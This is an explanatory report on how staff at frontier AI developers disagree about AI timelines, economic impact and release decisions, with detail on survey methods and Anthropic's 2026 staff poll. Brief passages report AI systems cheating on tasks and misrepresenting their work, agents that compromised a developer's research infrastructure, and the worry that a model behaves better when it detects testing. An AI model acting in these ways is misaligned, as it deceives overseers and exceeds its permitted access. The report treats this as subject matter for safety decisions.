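# Disagreement inside AI companies about timelines and impact, and what it means for safety decisions

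## What do AI developers disagree about?

A small number of companies train the most capable AI models. The best known of these frontier developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. People who work at them disagree about how soon AI will match human experts, what it will do to jobs, science and security, and whether particular models are safe enough to train or release. This matters to outsiders because the people who disagree also make the safety decisions or supply the evidence for them.

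By December 2026 AI systems do much of the developers' own work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best systems finish AI research tasks that take a human expert hours to days. In 2023 the limit was tasks that take an expert a few seconds. Anthropic's model, Claude, now writes more than 90% of the code the company adds to its codebase, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research. The same systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent what they have done.

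Much of the evidence on these questions stays inside the companies. New models usually go through internal deployment first, which means use within the company that built them, whether or not it ever releases them. Leading developers have stronger models than the ones they offer the public. Pistillo and colleagues note that the companies themselves describe their internal agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) as the real frontier. Employees can therefore see abilities and failures that outside experts learn about months later or never.

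### Dates, speed, effects and decisions

Two people who argue about "AI progress" may be answering different questions, such as when AI will reach some milestone, how fast it will improve afterwards, what effects it will have, or what their company should do in response.

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone, and the most useful kind gives a probability for each date. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (November 2025), a joint essay by two rival groups of forecasters, includes median dates for a demanding definition of human-level AI from three people who co-wrote the scenario "AI 2027". Daniel Kokotajlo said 2030, Thomas Larsen 2033 and Eli Lifland 2035. Each forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely to come before their median date as after it. The spread of dates that one forecaster thinks possible is within-person uncertainty,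 while the five years between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians are between-person disagreement. The AI 2027 group has since moved its forecasts about a year and a half earlier, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

When human-level AI will arrive is a separate question from how quickly AI will improve afterward. More than a decade ago, Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, asked experts to assume that human-level AI already existed and estimate how likely machines were to greatly surpass humans in most professions soon after. The median answer was 10% within two years and 75% within thirty. These estimates are old, but the conditional question is still a good way to keep someone's predicted arrival date from influencing their view of how fast AI will improve after that.

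In the fastest scenario, an intelligence explosion, AI that improves AI compresses years of progress into months or less. Whether automated research would produce one depends heavily on what economists call the returns to research effort, *r*. Better AI systems amount to a larger research workforce, which builds better systems, but each further improvement is harder to find. If *r* is above 1, the workforce's growth outweighs the rising difficulty and progress accelerates. At exactly 1 the pace holds steady, and below 1 progress slows. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from historical data on three subfields of AI. They calculate that if *r* stayed at those levels after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would be ten times faster than today within about 18 months.

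AI developers can also disagree about how much bottlenecks would limit progress. Researchers need computing power to test ideas, some tasks may resist automation, and a large training run can take three months or more however skilled its designers are. The limited data suggest that better software alone could not set off an intelligence explosion if experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest training runs grow. Nobody yet knows whether they do. Two engineers who disagree on this point could expect very different rates of progress after AI automates their jobs, even if they agree on when that will happen.

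When AI will affect the world is a separate question from when it will reach a given capability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, distinguishes when a capability first exists, when people build it into widely used products, and when it measurably changes the economy or security. The gaps can be long or short. American factories adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across manufacturing, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 could both be right.

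Developers also distinguish capability from impact in their statements. In January, Axios reported in *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected AI of Nobel Prize calibre within one or two years but job disruption in one to five. Anthropic has also published vastly different scenarios for the US economy. *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (Nolan, 2026) describes one in which AI matters about as much as the internet did and the gains come gradually, and another in which AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030, mostly on its own.

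Sarma and colleagues observe that two decision-makers who accept identical forecasts can still disagree about what a company should do, because they want different outcomes, face different constraints or tolerate different amounts of risk. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, strongly expects that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that drives its own development, and he steers OpenAI's research towards it. Yet he argues against greatly accelerating AI research in the short term and hopes that voluntary slowdowns become common. Amodei expects enormous benefits from AI, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he wants developers to improve their models more slowly.

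Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger from AI depends on how carefully developers train their models and whether they will hold one back, so the odds of harm are not fixed. If that is right, an employee's estimate of harm is partly a prediction about the employer, which makes staff opinion hard to interpret. An employee who says "the risk is low" might mean that the model could not do much damage, or that it could but the company will catch the problem in time.

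Two colleagues can agree about timelines and still disagree about whether to release a model. Suppose Ana and Ben work for the same developer, and both think there is a 50% chance that AI will automate their research by the end of 2028. A new model has just finished training. Ana would release it because she trusts the safety tests and thinks that defenders against cyberattacks need it. Ben would hold it back because he suspects that the model behaves better when it can tell that someone is testing it. If Ben's date were 2045 instead and the model were a weak one, both would vote to release it despite the 17-year gap between their timelines.

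An Asterisk essay brought together the "AI 2027" team and Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did. The two groups could not agree on how fast AI would advance once it automated AI research, but they agreed that independent auditors should examine frontier systems, that whistleblowers need stronger protection and that nobody should give current AI autonomous control of critical systems.

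### Milestones that sound alike

Some apparent disagreement about dates disappears when each person says what the date is for. The terms in common use set quite different bars:

- **Artificial general intelligence (AGI)** has no single meaning. OpenAI's charter refers to systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Surveys often use "high-level machine intelligence" instead, which for Müller and Bostrom meant AI that matches or beats an ordinary person in most lines of work.
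- **Strong AGI**, in the Asterisk essay, is AI that can do virtually everything humans can do, just as well as top humans, and faster and cheaper.
- **Powerful AI** is Amodei's term. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, starts the definition with a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, such as biology, programming and mathematics.
- **An automated coder**, for the AI Futures Project, is AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.
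- **An automated research intern** can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached this goal. OpenAI's next target, for March 2028, is an **automated AI researcher** that can advance the field under human supervision.

A company could have an automated coder and still need people to decide which research is worth doing, or have an automated AI researcher that is no use to a hospital. Small changes in wording also change forecasts substantially. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Sarma and colleagues attribute part of the 69-year gap to how the surveyors framed the question, since the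 two milestones sound so similar. They also find that much disagreement remains when everyone uses the same definition.

The most general milestones may be the least helpful for safety. Pachocki argues that AI becomes very useful or very dangerous once it surpasses enough human abilities, even if it does not match all of them. For example, a model that cannot reliably book a flight is still a serious safety concern if it can break into almost any computer network.

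### Colleagues, companies and outsiders

It also matters whose views are compared. Employees of the same company have the most in common, because many of them use the same internal models and can read the same test results. Their disagreements therefore owe less to unequal access to evidence and more to judgement, although a salesperson and a safety researcher at the same company do not see the same things. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. Anthropic, which surveyed its staff in August 2026, has published far more about its employees' views than other developers have. For other companies, the public depends largely on individuals who speak up and on press reports, including recent ones of staff fears about unreleased models.

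Comparisons between companies usually rest on official targets and leaders' essays, neither of which measures what the workforce thinks. OpenAI's March 2028 target, for example, shows what the company is trying to do, but not how many of its researchers expect it to succeed. People also do not always divide along company lines. Pachocki and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, both signed the Chan paper, alongside academics and a scientist from Microsoft.

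Comparing developers with outside experts involves the most differences at once. Developers know more about unreleased models. They also work for firms that are among the largest investors in AI, and Sarma and colleagues note that these investors often make the most aggressive claims about timelines. Outside experts also differ in what they forecast. Computer scientists tend to forecast AI's capabilities, while economists tend to forecast its effects.

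### The decisions at stake

Disagreement affects safety when a developer must decide whether to start a training run (the long, expensive computation that produces a new model), whether to let its own staff and agents use the model, and then whether to release it to the public. The developer can also pause at any stage. Pistillo and colleagues find that people still make these decisions, typically senior people such as chief executives, chief scientists and members of safety committees.

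They do so partly under rules the companies wrote for themselves. A safety framework, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework or Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, is a developer's published rules on which capabilities require which safeguards, and who decides. Frameworks include capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, for instance in cyberattack or biological research, that trigger stronger safeguards once a model reaches them. Developers publish a system card with a model to report its tests and the safety decisions taken. A risk report is a developer's written argument about how much risk its models pose, and can cover models the public has never used.

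OpenAI used some of these mechanisms in the summer of 2026. In July the company discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. On August 7 preliminary evidence suggested that one model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level for cyber capabilities under the Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI confined work on it to more secure environments. Over the next week, in the training work that OpenAI analysed, researchers cut the computing power they used for Astra-class models by 59%. They moved most of it to other models, and the total hardly changed. That outcome could satisfy an employee who wanted to contain one dangerous model, but not a colleague who wanted AI development as a whole to slow down.

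## How are developers' views surveyed, and where do surveys mislead?

Outsiders learn what AI developers think from company-wide polls, small surveys of selected staff, interviews, standing panels of experts, and open letters. Who responds and what they are asked to do vary by method, so the same workforce can look united in one and divided in another.

### Polling the whole company

In August 2026 Anthropic polled its staff, and the polling firm Morning Consult put mostly the same questions to American adults. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of staff and 39% of the public expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The staff poll ran from August 9 to 12 and drew 1,334 responses from across all departments, according to a Korean-language summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). Morning Consult weighted its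 10,980 responses to match the US adult population. Anthropic did not weight its staff's answers, so if engineers replied more readily than salespeople, the results lean towards engineers' views.

A poll like this shows roughly how common a view is among the employees who answered, but not how sure they are. The 91% would be the same whether each of those employees thought a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 was barely more likely than not or practically certain. The question also concerned only what will be technically possible, whether or not anyone uses it. The 1,334 responses would be stronger evidence of employees' views at a company of 1,500 people than at one of 5,000.

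Members of the public could answer "don't know", and 12% to 21% did, depending on the question. The researchers left those answers out of the percentages, so the 39% is a share of adults with an opinion. The share of all adults asked is roughly 31% to 34%. Staff could skip a question but could not answer "don't know", so some unsure employees presumably picked a date anyway. That cannot explain most of the gap, though. Even if a fifth of the staff were unsure and all of them had picked 2030 or earlier, 71% of staff would still have given that answer because they believed it.

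Skipped questions cause a further problem when an analysis needs several answers from each person. Sacher and colleagues used an economic model to calculate the growth implied by each person's answers, but could do so for only 1,093 of the 1,334 staff and 3,259 of the roughly 5,500 members of the public whom Morning Consult had asked about 2030. Small differences also deserve little weight. When the firm asked a new sample of adults about Nobel-level discoveries in September, the figure rose from 39% to 44%.

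### Small surveys and interviews

A year earlier, Anthropic had surveyed a much smaller group, 132 of its engineers and researchers, about how they used Claude (*How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, 2025). Sixty-eight of them answered posts in internal chat channels. To find the rest, Anthropic picked 20 varied teams and messaged five to ten people on each. Of the 207 people it messaged, 31% replied.

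Neither route produces a random sample. Anthropic acknowledges that people who were especially engaged with Claude or had strong opinions may have been more likely to respond, and that the findings probably do not apply to other organisations. Such a survey can show that an experience occurs in many teams, but not what percentage of all engineers share it.

Survey answers can also be checked against records of people's work. Anthropic staff estimated that Claude made them 50% more productive on average. This is roughly consistent with the company's records, which show that each engineer merged 67% more code changes per day when the engineering organisation adopted Claude Code, the company's coding tool. But the changes might have become smaller or less important, and METR, a nonprofit that studies AI, had found that experienced developers working on familiar code overestimated how much AI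 helped them.

The answers were not anonymous either. The first item in Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, the study's questionnaire, is the employee's name. Later items cover their team, how many people report to them and when they joined, which would identify many of them anyway. Anthropic warns that staff may have exaggerated Claude's benefits and recommends collecting answers anonymously in future. A lack of anonymity could also distort forecasts, though the direction is harder to guess. An employee might repeat the chief executive's predicted date to seem loyal, or play down a fear about a model that their manager wants to release. The pressure to shade answers is greatest when the company will use them to decide what safeguards a model needs.

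Surveys can also mislead because people read the same words differently. More than half the respondents said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work to Claude. Some may have meant work that nobody needs to check, while others may have meant work that needs only a quick look.

Semi-structured interviews can clear up that kind of ambiguity. The interviewer works from a set list of topics but can ask what someone means. Anthropic interviewed 53 of the survey respondents. One was optimistic about the short term but expected AI to end up doing everything and make "me and many others irrelevant". A multiple-choice question about optimism would have captured only one of those two views.

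Interviews are useful for learning people's reasons but unreliable for estimating how many people hold a view. Anthropic interviewed the first 53 people to respond, so its interviews have all the biases of the survey and also favour people who reply quickly. Even with a better sample, counting how many people mention a topic can mislead. If ten people bring up a worry unprompted, the other 43 may share it without having thought to mention it.

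### Standing panels of experts

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same experts about once a month for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. The panel's primary paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), describes the first three rounds, in which 339 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy took part. The median expert spends 44 minutes on each survey. A year of full participation pays $2,000, and experts can also win prizes for accuracy, under scoring rules that give them their best expected score when they report what they really believe.

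However, frontier developers are hard to recruit. Of the 1,640 people on the researchers' list of industry candidates, 57 completed a survey (3.5%), compared with 96 of the 881 on the policy list (11%). Employees of the leading AI labs made up 18% of the people the researchers invited but only 8% of those who answered. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, made up 14% of those invited and 28% of those who answered.

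Murphy and colleagues correct for this by giving more weight to the lab employees who did respond, which raises their share of the panel to 16%. Their main results hardly changed. But weighting only works if lab employees who join a panel think like those who ignore the invitation, and researchers can't check that from the responses. Several panellists also decline to answer particular questions because they have inside information, and an insider's forecast would be most valuable on those questions.

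Only 20 of LEAP's industry respondents worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia combined, so its results provide some evidence about experts in general but very little about the staff of any one developer.

A panel tracks changes of mind better than a one-off survey because it questions the same people again. If a new sample gives earlier dates than an old one, the experts may have changed their minds, or different experts may have replied. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports what its authors believed was the first attempt, made in 2019, to recontact researchers from an earlier survey. Their forecasts for human-level machine intelligence had barely changed, even though researchers in 2019 expected many smaller milestones sooner than those surveyed in 2016 had. The LEAP panel first repeated one of its own questions in its eighth round, according to the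 Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Panels also lose members, and experts completed 23% fewer LEAP surveys in the second round than in the first.

### Open letters

A widely signed letter records only support, though people sometimes read it as a poll. Employees may not sign because they disagree, have no opinion, dislike one sentence, worry about their jobs or never saw the letter. If 300 people at a company of 3,000 sign a call for slower development, at least 10% of the staff were willing to support that text in public, but readers can't tell what the other 90% think. Signing in public can be risky for an employee, so a signature is better evidence of strong feeling than a tick on an anonymous form.

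In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). The researchers broadly agreed that work on reducing AI's risks deserved higher priority, but they disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better. A letter like the two prominent ones about AI safety that circulated that year could have captured only the agreement.

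### How wording changes the answer

That 2023 survey also produced two forecasts 69 years apart, 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Grace and colleagues asked 1,714 people when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked 774 people the same about every *occupation*.

Although an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, the gap was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 editions of the survey. Grace and colleagues do not know why, but they offer several possibilities:

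- Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
- Before the question about all occupations, people had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking about hard cases may have pushed their dates back.
- People may have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks".
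- They may have forecast when employers would actually replace workers, although the question told them to consider only whether machines could do the job.

The answer format also affected the forecasts. Half the participants saw fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and gave the number of years until each. The other half saw fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and gave the probability that AI would reach the milestone by then. For machines that can do every task, the 50% point was 17 years away (about 2040) in the first format and 34 years away (about 2057) in the second. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so the researchers gave them equal weight, which produced the well-known estimate of 2047.

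These dates are outdated. Respondents gave them in 2023, the year GPT-4 came out, and the date for tasks was already 13 years earlier than in the 2022 edition. A journal published the study in October 2025 (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), but the answers are still those from 2023. No newer edition seems to have appeared by April 2026, when Sarma and colleagues reviewed the field and cited none. The survey's findings on wording effects are still the most relevant, because a company that polls its staff today has to choose between the same question formats.

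Even careful forecasters can misread a question. LEAP asked its panellists what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid progress" in 2030 as the best description of how AI had developed. The average answer was 23%, and Murphy and colleagues at first reported this as the chance that the average expert gave to rapid progress. titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* showed that these two figures can differ substantially. Suppose an expert thinks that rapid progress has a 23% chance. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to recognise it, and if it does not, she expects 20% to choose "rapid" anyway. Her best answer to LEAP's question is then 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or 36%. At least one panellist admitted he had answered the wrong question. The team corrected the report's wording, but nobody can tell how many others made the same mistake.

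A figure given in or alongside a question can also act as an anchor, which people start from and adjust too little. When LEAP asked what share of US work hours would involve help from generative AI in 2030, it told panellists that the current share was 2%. A later version of the underlying study implied about 4%. The median forecast was 18%, nine times the figure panellists saw but only about four times the later estimate. Without a second group that saw the higher figure, we can't tell how much the 2% lowered the forecasts.

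The dates that AI companies' leaders publish are obvious anchors for their employees. If a thousand people each start from the same essay and adjust a little, the survey has a thousand answers but far fewer independent judgements. Some methods, such as the Delphi method, expose people to others' views on purpose. Experts answer anonymously, see feedback from the group and then revise their answers. Anyone who uses this method with staff should keep the first round of answers, because later rounds will look more united even if nobody has learned anything.

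### Separating doubt from disagreement

A median on its own hides most of what a survey found. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, from AI Impacts, the group behind the 2023 survey, makes this point using the combined questions about tasks and occupations. The median expert gave full automation a 20% chance by 2048, but a quarter gave it less than 1% and another quarter more than 60%. The experts may not have realised how far apart they were. When Grace and colleagues asked them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when machines will be able to do every task, only 10% said "a lot".

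A wide spread of forecasts can come from within-person uncertainty, between-person disagreement or both. A standard result in statistics, the law of total variance, separates the two. Pick a respondent at random, then pick a date at random from that person's forecast, and call the result T. Then:

Var(T) = average within-person variance + variance of personal means

Variance measures spread, and the standard deviation is its square root. In a hypothetical example, four employees expect a milestone in 2, 3, 5 and 10 years on average, each with a standard deviation of 3 years. The within-person variance is 3², or 9. The four means average 5 years and differ from that by −3, −2, 0 and 5. The squares of those differences are 9, 4, 0 and 25, and their average, 9.5, is the between-person variance. The total variance is 18.5, and disagreement between the employees accounts for 51% of it.

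If the four argue until they all accept 5 years as their average, but none of them becomes more certain, the standard deviation of their combined forecast falls only from 4.3 years to 3. A manager would still have to plan for a wide range of dates.

One person can also make a group look divided. Removing the colleague who expects to wait 10 years cuts the between-person variance from 9.5 to about 1.6, and disagreement then makes up only 15% of the total variance.

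The variation in LEAP's real forecasts splits almost exactly as it does for the four employees. Across all the questions that let experts express uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the variation to each forecaster's own uncertainty and 51% to disagreement between forecasters. For most of these questions, they asked for a median and for the 25th and 75th percentiles, the values that an expert thinks the outcome has a 25% and a 75% chance of falling below, and then fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers. The curves are least reliable at the extremes, which the experts never described, and extreme values strongly affect variance. If the experts' ranges were too narrow, the calculation also overstates the share that comes from disagreement.

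The half-and-half result is an average over many questions. On the question about work hours, each forecaster's own uncertainty explained 65% of the variation for 2025 and 53% for 2030. The result also may not hold inside a company, because LEAP's experts come from many professions and employers, and colleagues at one developer may disagree less. Measuring the split there would require a staff survey that asks each person for a range, because nobody can calculate it from a single date per person.

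### A specification for a staff survey on timelines

- Invite all staff, and publish how many people were eligible and how many answered, by department and seniority.
- Have an outside organisation collect the answers without names, and give the employer results only for groups large enough to hide individuals.
- Define a milestone that an outsider could later check, and state whether the question is about what AI can do or about how widely people use it.
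- Ask for the dates by which the milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. Give a random half of the staff fixed dates instead, and report both sets of results.
- Offer "don't know" and "I can't answer because of confidential information" as separate options, and report how many people chose each.
- Collect forecasts before showing anyone else's, then ask which published forecasts people have read.
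- Publish the full spread of answers, with within-person uncertainty and between-person disagreement shown separately.
- Put the same questions to the same people every six months.

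## How much do employees of one company differ in their forecasts?

Anthropic's employees nearly all agree on some questions and split almost evenly on others, though they seem united when compared with the American public.

Anthropic's August 2026 poll covered five topics: what AI will be able to do, how widely employers will adopt it, how independently it will work, how much time it will save, and whether people who lose their jobs will find new ones. To measure the first, Anthropic listed eight tasks, from writing an everyday email to making a Nobel-level discovery, and asked when AI would be able to do each as well as a skilled professional. Staff answered the forward-looking questions for 2030. The Korean-language summary *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* reports that half of the 10,980 US adults also answered for 2030 and the other half for 2027.

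Sacher and colleagues found large gaps between the two groups:

| | Anthropic staff | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
| Average share of their own working hours that they expect AI to be able to cover by 2030 | 75% | 28% (people with jobs) |
| Think that by 2030 AI could do 80% or more of the work they do now | over half | 5% (people with jobs) |
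| Say that AI cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less | 59% | 26% (people who use AI at work) |
| Median US growth in 2030 implied by their answers | 17.1% | 5.4% |

The two groups largely agree about which tasks AI can do today, so they disagree mostly about how much its capabilities will improve over the next four years.

### Where staff agree and where they split

One measure of disagreement on a yes-or-no question is the chance that two people picked at random gave different answers. If a share *p* of the group said yes, that chance is 2 × *p* × (1 − *p*). On the question about Nobel-level discoveries, it is 16% among Anthropic staff (2 × 0.91 × 0.09) and 48% among US adults.

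The pattern reverses when people predict whether AI will be able to do at least 80% of their own work. Two US workers would differ only about 10% of the time, because 95% of US workers expect AI to be able to do less than 80%. Two Anthropic employees would differ almost half the time, if the share who expect 80% or more is not far above half. The same workforce can therefore look united or divided depending on the threshold a survey uses.

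The staff average also gives a rough idea of what the more cautious employees expect. If exactly half the staff answered 80% or more, that half averaged between 80% and 100%, so the other half must have averaged between 50% and 70% for the overall average to be 75%. As a group, even these more cautious employees expect AI to cover about twice as large a share of their work as the average US worker expects. Some individuals could be much more sceptical, since a few answers of 10% would barely move the average.

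Employees also differ in how much time they say AI already saves them. While 59% say it cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, the other 41% report smaller savings or none. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August AI agents were doing six hours of interactive work for every hour an employee worked. Human attention now limits what people can do with those agents. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. An engineer who can check code with automatic tests will probably save more time than a lawyer who has to read every line of a contract, so their forecasts may well differ too.

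The question about people's own jobs covered only their current work, which may not be the work they do in 2030. Supervising agents has already grown from 10% to 22% of employees' daily interactions with AI in half a year, according to *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (Zhou, 2026), a newsletter summary of Anthropic's findings. An employee could expect AI to do 90% of today's tasks and still expect to work full-time on new ones.

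### How much of AI research will AI do?

Staff also estimated the share of the work in developing a new AI model that AI could do by the end of 2030. The median answer was 95%, according to IT之家's *Anthropic内部调查* (2026), a Chinese news report. This is the poll's most important question for safety, because automated AI research could set off an intelligence explosion. But the respondents came from every department, so some of them have presumably never trained a model.

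When answers are this close to 100%, small differences between them can imply very different speeds. Suppose that AI's share of the work took no time and people's share took as long as before. If AI did 80% of the work, a project would finish 5 times faster (1 ÷ 0.20). At 95% it would finish 20 times faster, and at 99%, 100 times faster. Two colleagues who answered 95% and 99% would therefore be expecting speed-ups that differ by a factor of five. Real speed-ups would be smaller, since AI's share also takes time and experiments need computing power.

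### Do the 9% really disagree?

If every respondent answered the question about Nobel-level discoveries, about 120 employees (9%) did not expect AI to be capable of one by 2030. Their views may not be very different from their colleagues'. The 9% would include someone who expects the capability in 2031 as well as someone who expects it to take a century. Employees who put the chance by 2030 at 45% would probably also be included, though they differ little from a colleague in the majority who puts it at 55%. The deadline was only about four years away, so some of the 9% probably expect a short delay.

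Staff may also have interpreted the question in different ways. Anthropic asked when AI would match a skilled professional at each task, but most skilled scientists never make a Nobel-level discovery. One employee may have pictured a single breakthrough after thousands of attempts, and another an AI that makes such discoveries regularly. They may also have disagreed about whether the AI must choose the problem itself or how much a human scientist may help. Doubts about adoption should not explain the "no" answers, because the question was only about what would be technically possible.

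Anthropic could investigate this by comparing each person's answers across the survey. If the 9% also expect AI to do a much smaller share of their own work than their colleagues expect, they probably expect slower progress in general. If their other answers look like everyone else's, they more likely applied a stricter definition of "Nobel-level".

The 91% of staff who expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery may disagree about much else. Suppose that 55% of staff expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their work, and 45% do not. Even if that 45% includes all of the 9% who don't expect a Nobel-level discovery, the other 36% of staff would expect AI to be able to make such a discovery but not to do 80% of their own work.

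Those two beliefs are compatible, because an AI might solve a famous problem in chemistry and still not know why a team abandoned a project two years ago. When Anthropic interviewed its engineers in 2025, they said they kept high-level design for themselves, as well as decisions that required "taste" or knowledge of the organisation.

### Growth forecasts that nobody made

Anthropic got the 17.1% figure by feeding each employee's answers into an economic model and taking the median of the results, rather than by asking staff for a growth rate. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes the model. The US economy would double in about four and a half years at 17.1% annual growth, compared with 13 years at the public's 5.4%.

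Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* describes an "extreme" scenario in which AI does nearly all knowledge work on its own and annual growth reaches 15%. More than half of the employees in the calculation gave answers that imply faster growth than that, with the typical employee's answers implying growth slightly above 15%.

If Anthropic had asked staff directly for a growth rate, they might have given much lower figures. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a median growth forecast of 2.5% in each of the several groups surveyed. Experts expected only around 4% even if AI surpassed humans at many cognitive and physical tasks. Fortune (2026) reported that the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas reject predictions of double-digit growth in the next decade. They calculate that growth of 16.6% a year would make people ten times richer in 15 years. An employee could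 agree with them and still have an implied figure of 17% by giving high answers about capability and time savings.

Economic models can also turn modest differences between people's answers into large differences in results. A calculation much simpler than Anthropic's might multiply the share of work AI can do, the share of employers that adopt it and the share of time it saves. Someone who answers 80% to all three gets 51%, more than twice the 22% that someone who answers 60% gets. Sacher and colleagues found that beliefs about time savings contributed most to the gap in implied growth between staff and the public. Since staff are also split on time savings, their implied growth rates probably vary widely too.

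### Unemployment

In a study reported by IT之家, most Anthropic employees expected US unemployment to exceed 12% in 2030, while most US workers expected about 8% or less. The rate was 4.2% when the study came out.

Among both staff and the public, people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment. Sacher and colleagues found that this relationship was very similar in the two groups, and concluded that the groups probably do not hold different theories of the labour market. By the same reasoning, two colleagues who disagree about unemployment may really disagree about how capable AI will become.

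That is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The relationship is an average, so two employees who both expect AI to do 80% of their work could still forecast unemployment of 6% and 20%. Some people may also give high numbers whenever a question concerns AI, which would produce the same pattern even if they had no particular theory of how automation affects jobs.

A forecast of unemployment "above 12%" also covers very different futures. Tao Lin, a safeguards researcher at Anthropic, considers it very likely that "pretty much all humans on Earth will become unemployable". Lin said this in an interview, which Wilkins (2026) criticised in *Anthropic Researcher Says Pretty Much All Humans Will Become "Permanently Unemployable"*. A colleague who expects 13% unemployment and a deep recession would also forecast "above 12%".

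Wilkins points out that the interview appeared days before Anthropic's stock-market listing, and that employees who own shares benefit when investors believe AI is powerful. This is a reason for caution about public statements by staff, but it is a weaker objection to the August poll, because one answer among 1,334 could hardly affect the share price.

### Missing answers and a company-run poll

Anthropic's growth calculation covers 1,093 of the 1,334 employees, leaving out 241 because they skipped questions. If all 241 had implied growth below 17.1%, the median could have fallen as far as the 39th percentile of the published calculation. If all had been above 17.1%, it could have risen as far as the 61st.

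The same calculation for the public gives a much wider range, from about the 16th to the 84th percentile, because many more people are missing. The staff figure is therefore more reliable, at least as a summary of those who took part.

Differences between departments could also distort the staff average, because Anthropic did not weight the answers. Among the public, expectations vary by occupation. Mechanics and production and transport workers expect AI to take over the smallest share of their work, while people in technology, business and finance expect it to take over more.

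Experience also varies between Anthropic's teams. According to Zhou, about a third of its machine-learning managers say they are hiring fewer people because of AI, compared with a fifth of its software engineering managers.

Suppose that engineers expect AI to cover 85% of their work and everyone else expects 60%. If engineers sent in 60% of the replies but made up only 45% of the workforce, the survey average would be 75%, while the correct average would be 71%. This 4-point error would matter little for the 47-point gap with the public, but a manager who saw only the 75% average would miss the 25-point gap between engineers and everyone else.

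Anthropic also ran the staff poll itself, and employees who disagree with their leaders may have softened their answers or not replied. This would make staff views look more alike than they are, so the poll is better evidence of the gap between Anthropic and the public than of how much Anthropic's employees differ.

Anthropic says the answers are not its plans or official forecasts. Its chief economist, Peter McCrory, justified publishing them by saying that the company is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in using AI, so changes inside it may show what is coming elsewhere. That is a good reason to study how employees work now, but a weaker reason to trust their forecasts for 2030, because early experience of a technology does not reveal how quickly it will improve.

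### The same tool, different results

When Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, their experiences with Claude differed widely. The survey mostly measured how much Claude helped them at the time, but people's forecasts often start from their own experience. By their own estimates, Claude's average boost to their productivity had risen from 20% to 50% in a year, and the share of their work in which they used it had risen from 28% to 59%. The 28% is a rough estimate because respondents had to recall their past use and choose from bands 20 percentage points wide.

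About 18 people, or 14%, said Claude had more than doubled their productivity. They account for more than 14 percentage points of the average gain of 50%, so the other 86% must have averaged a gain of less than 42%.

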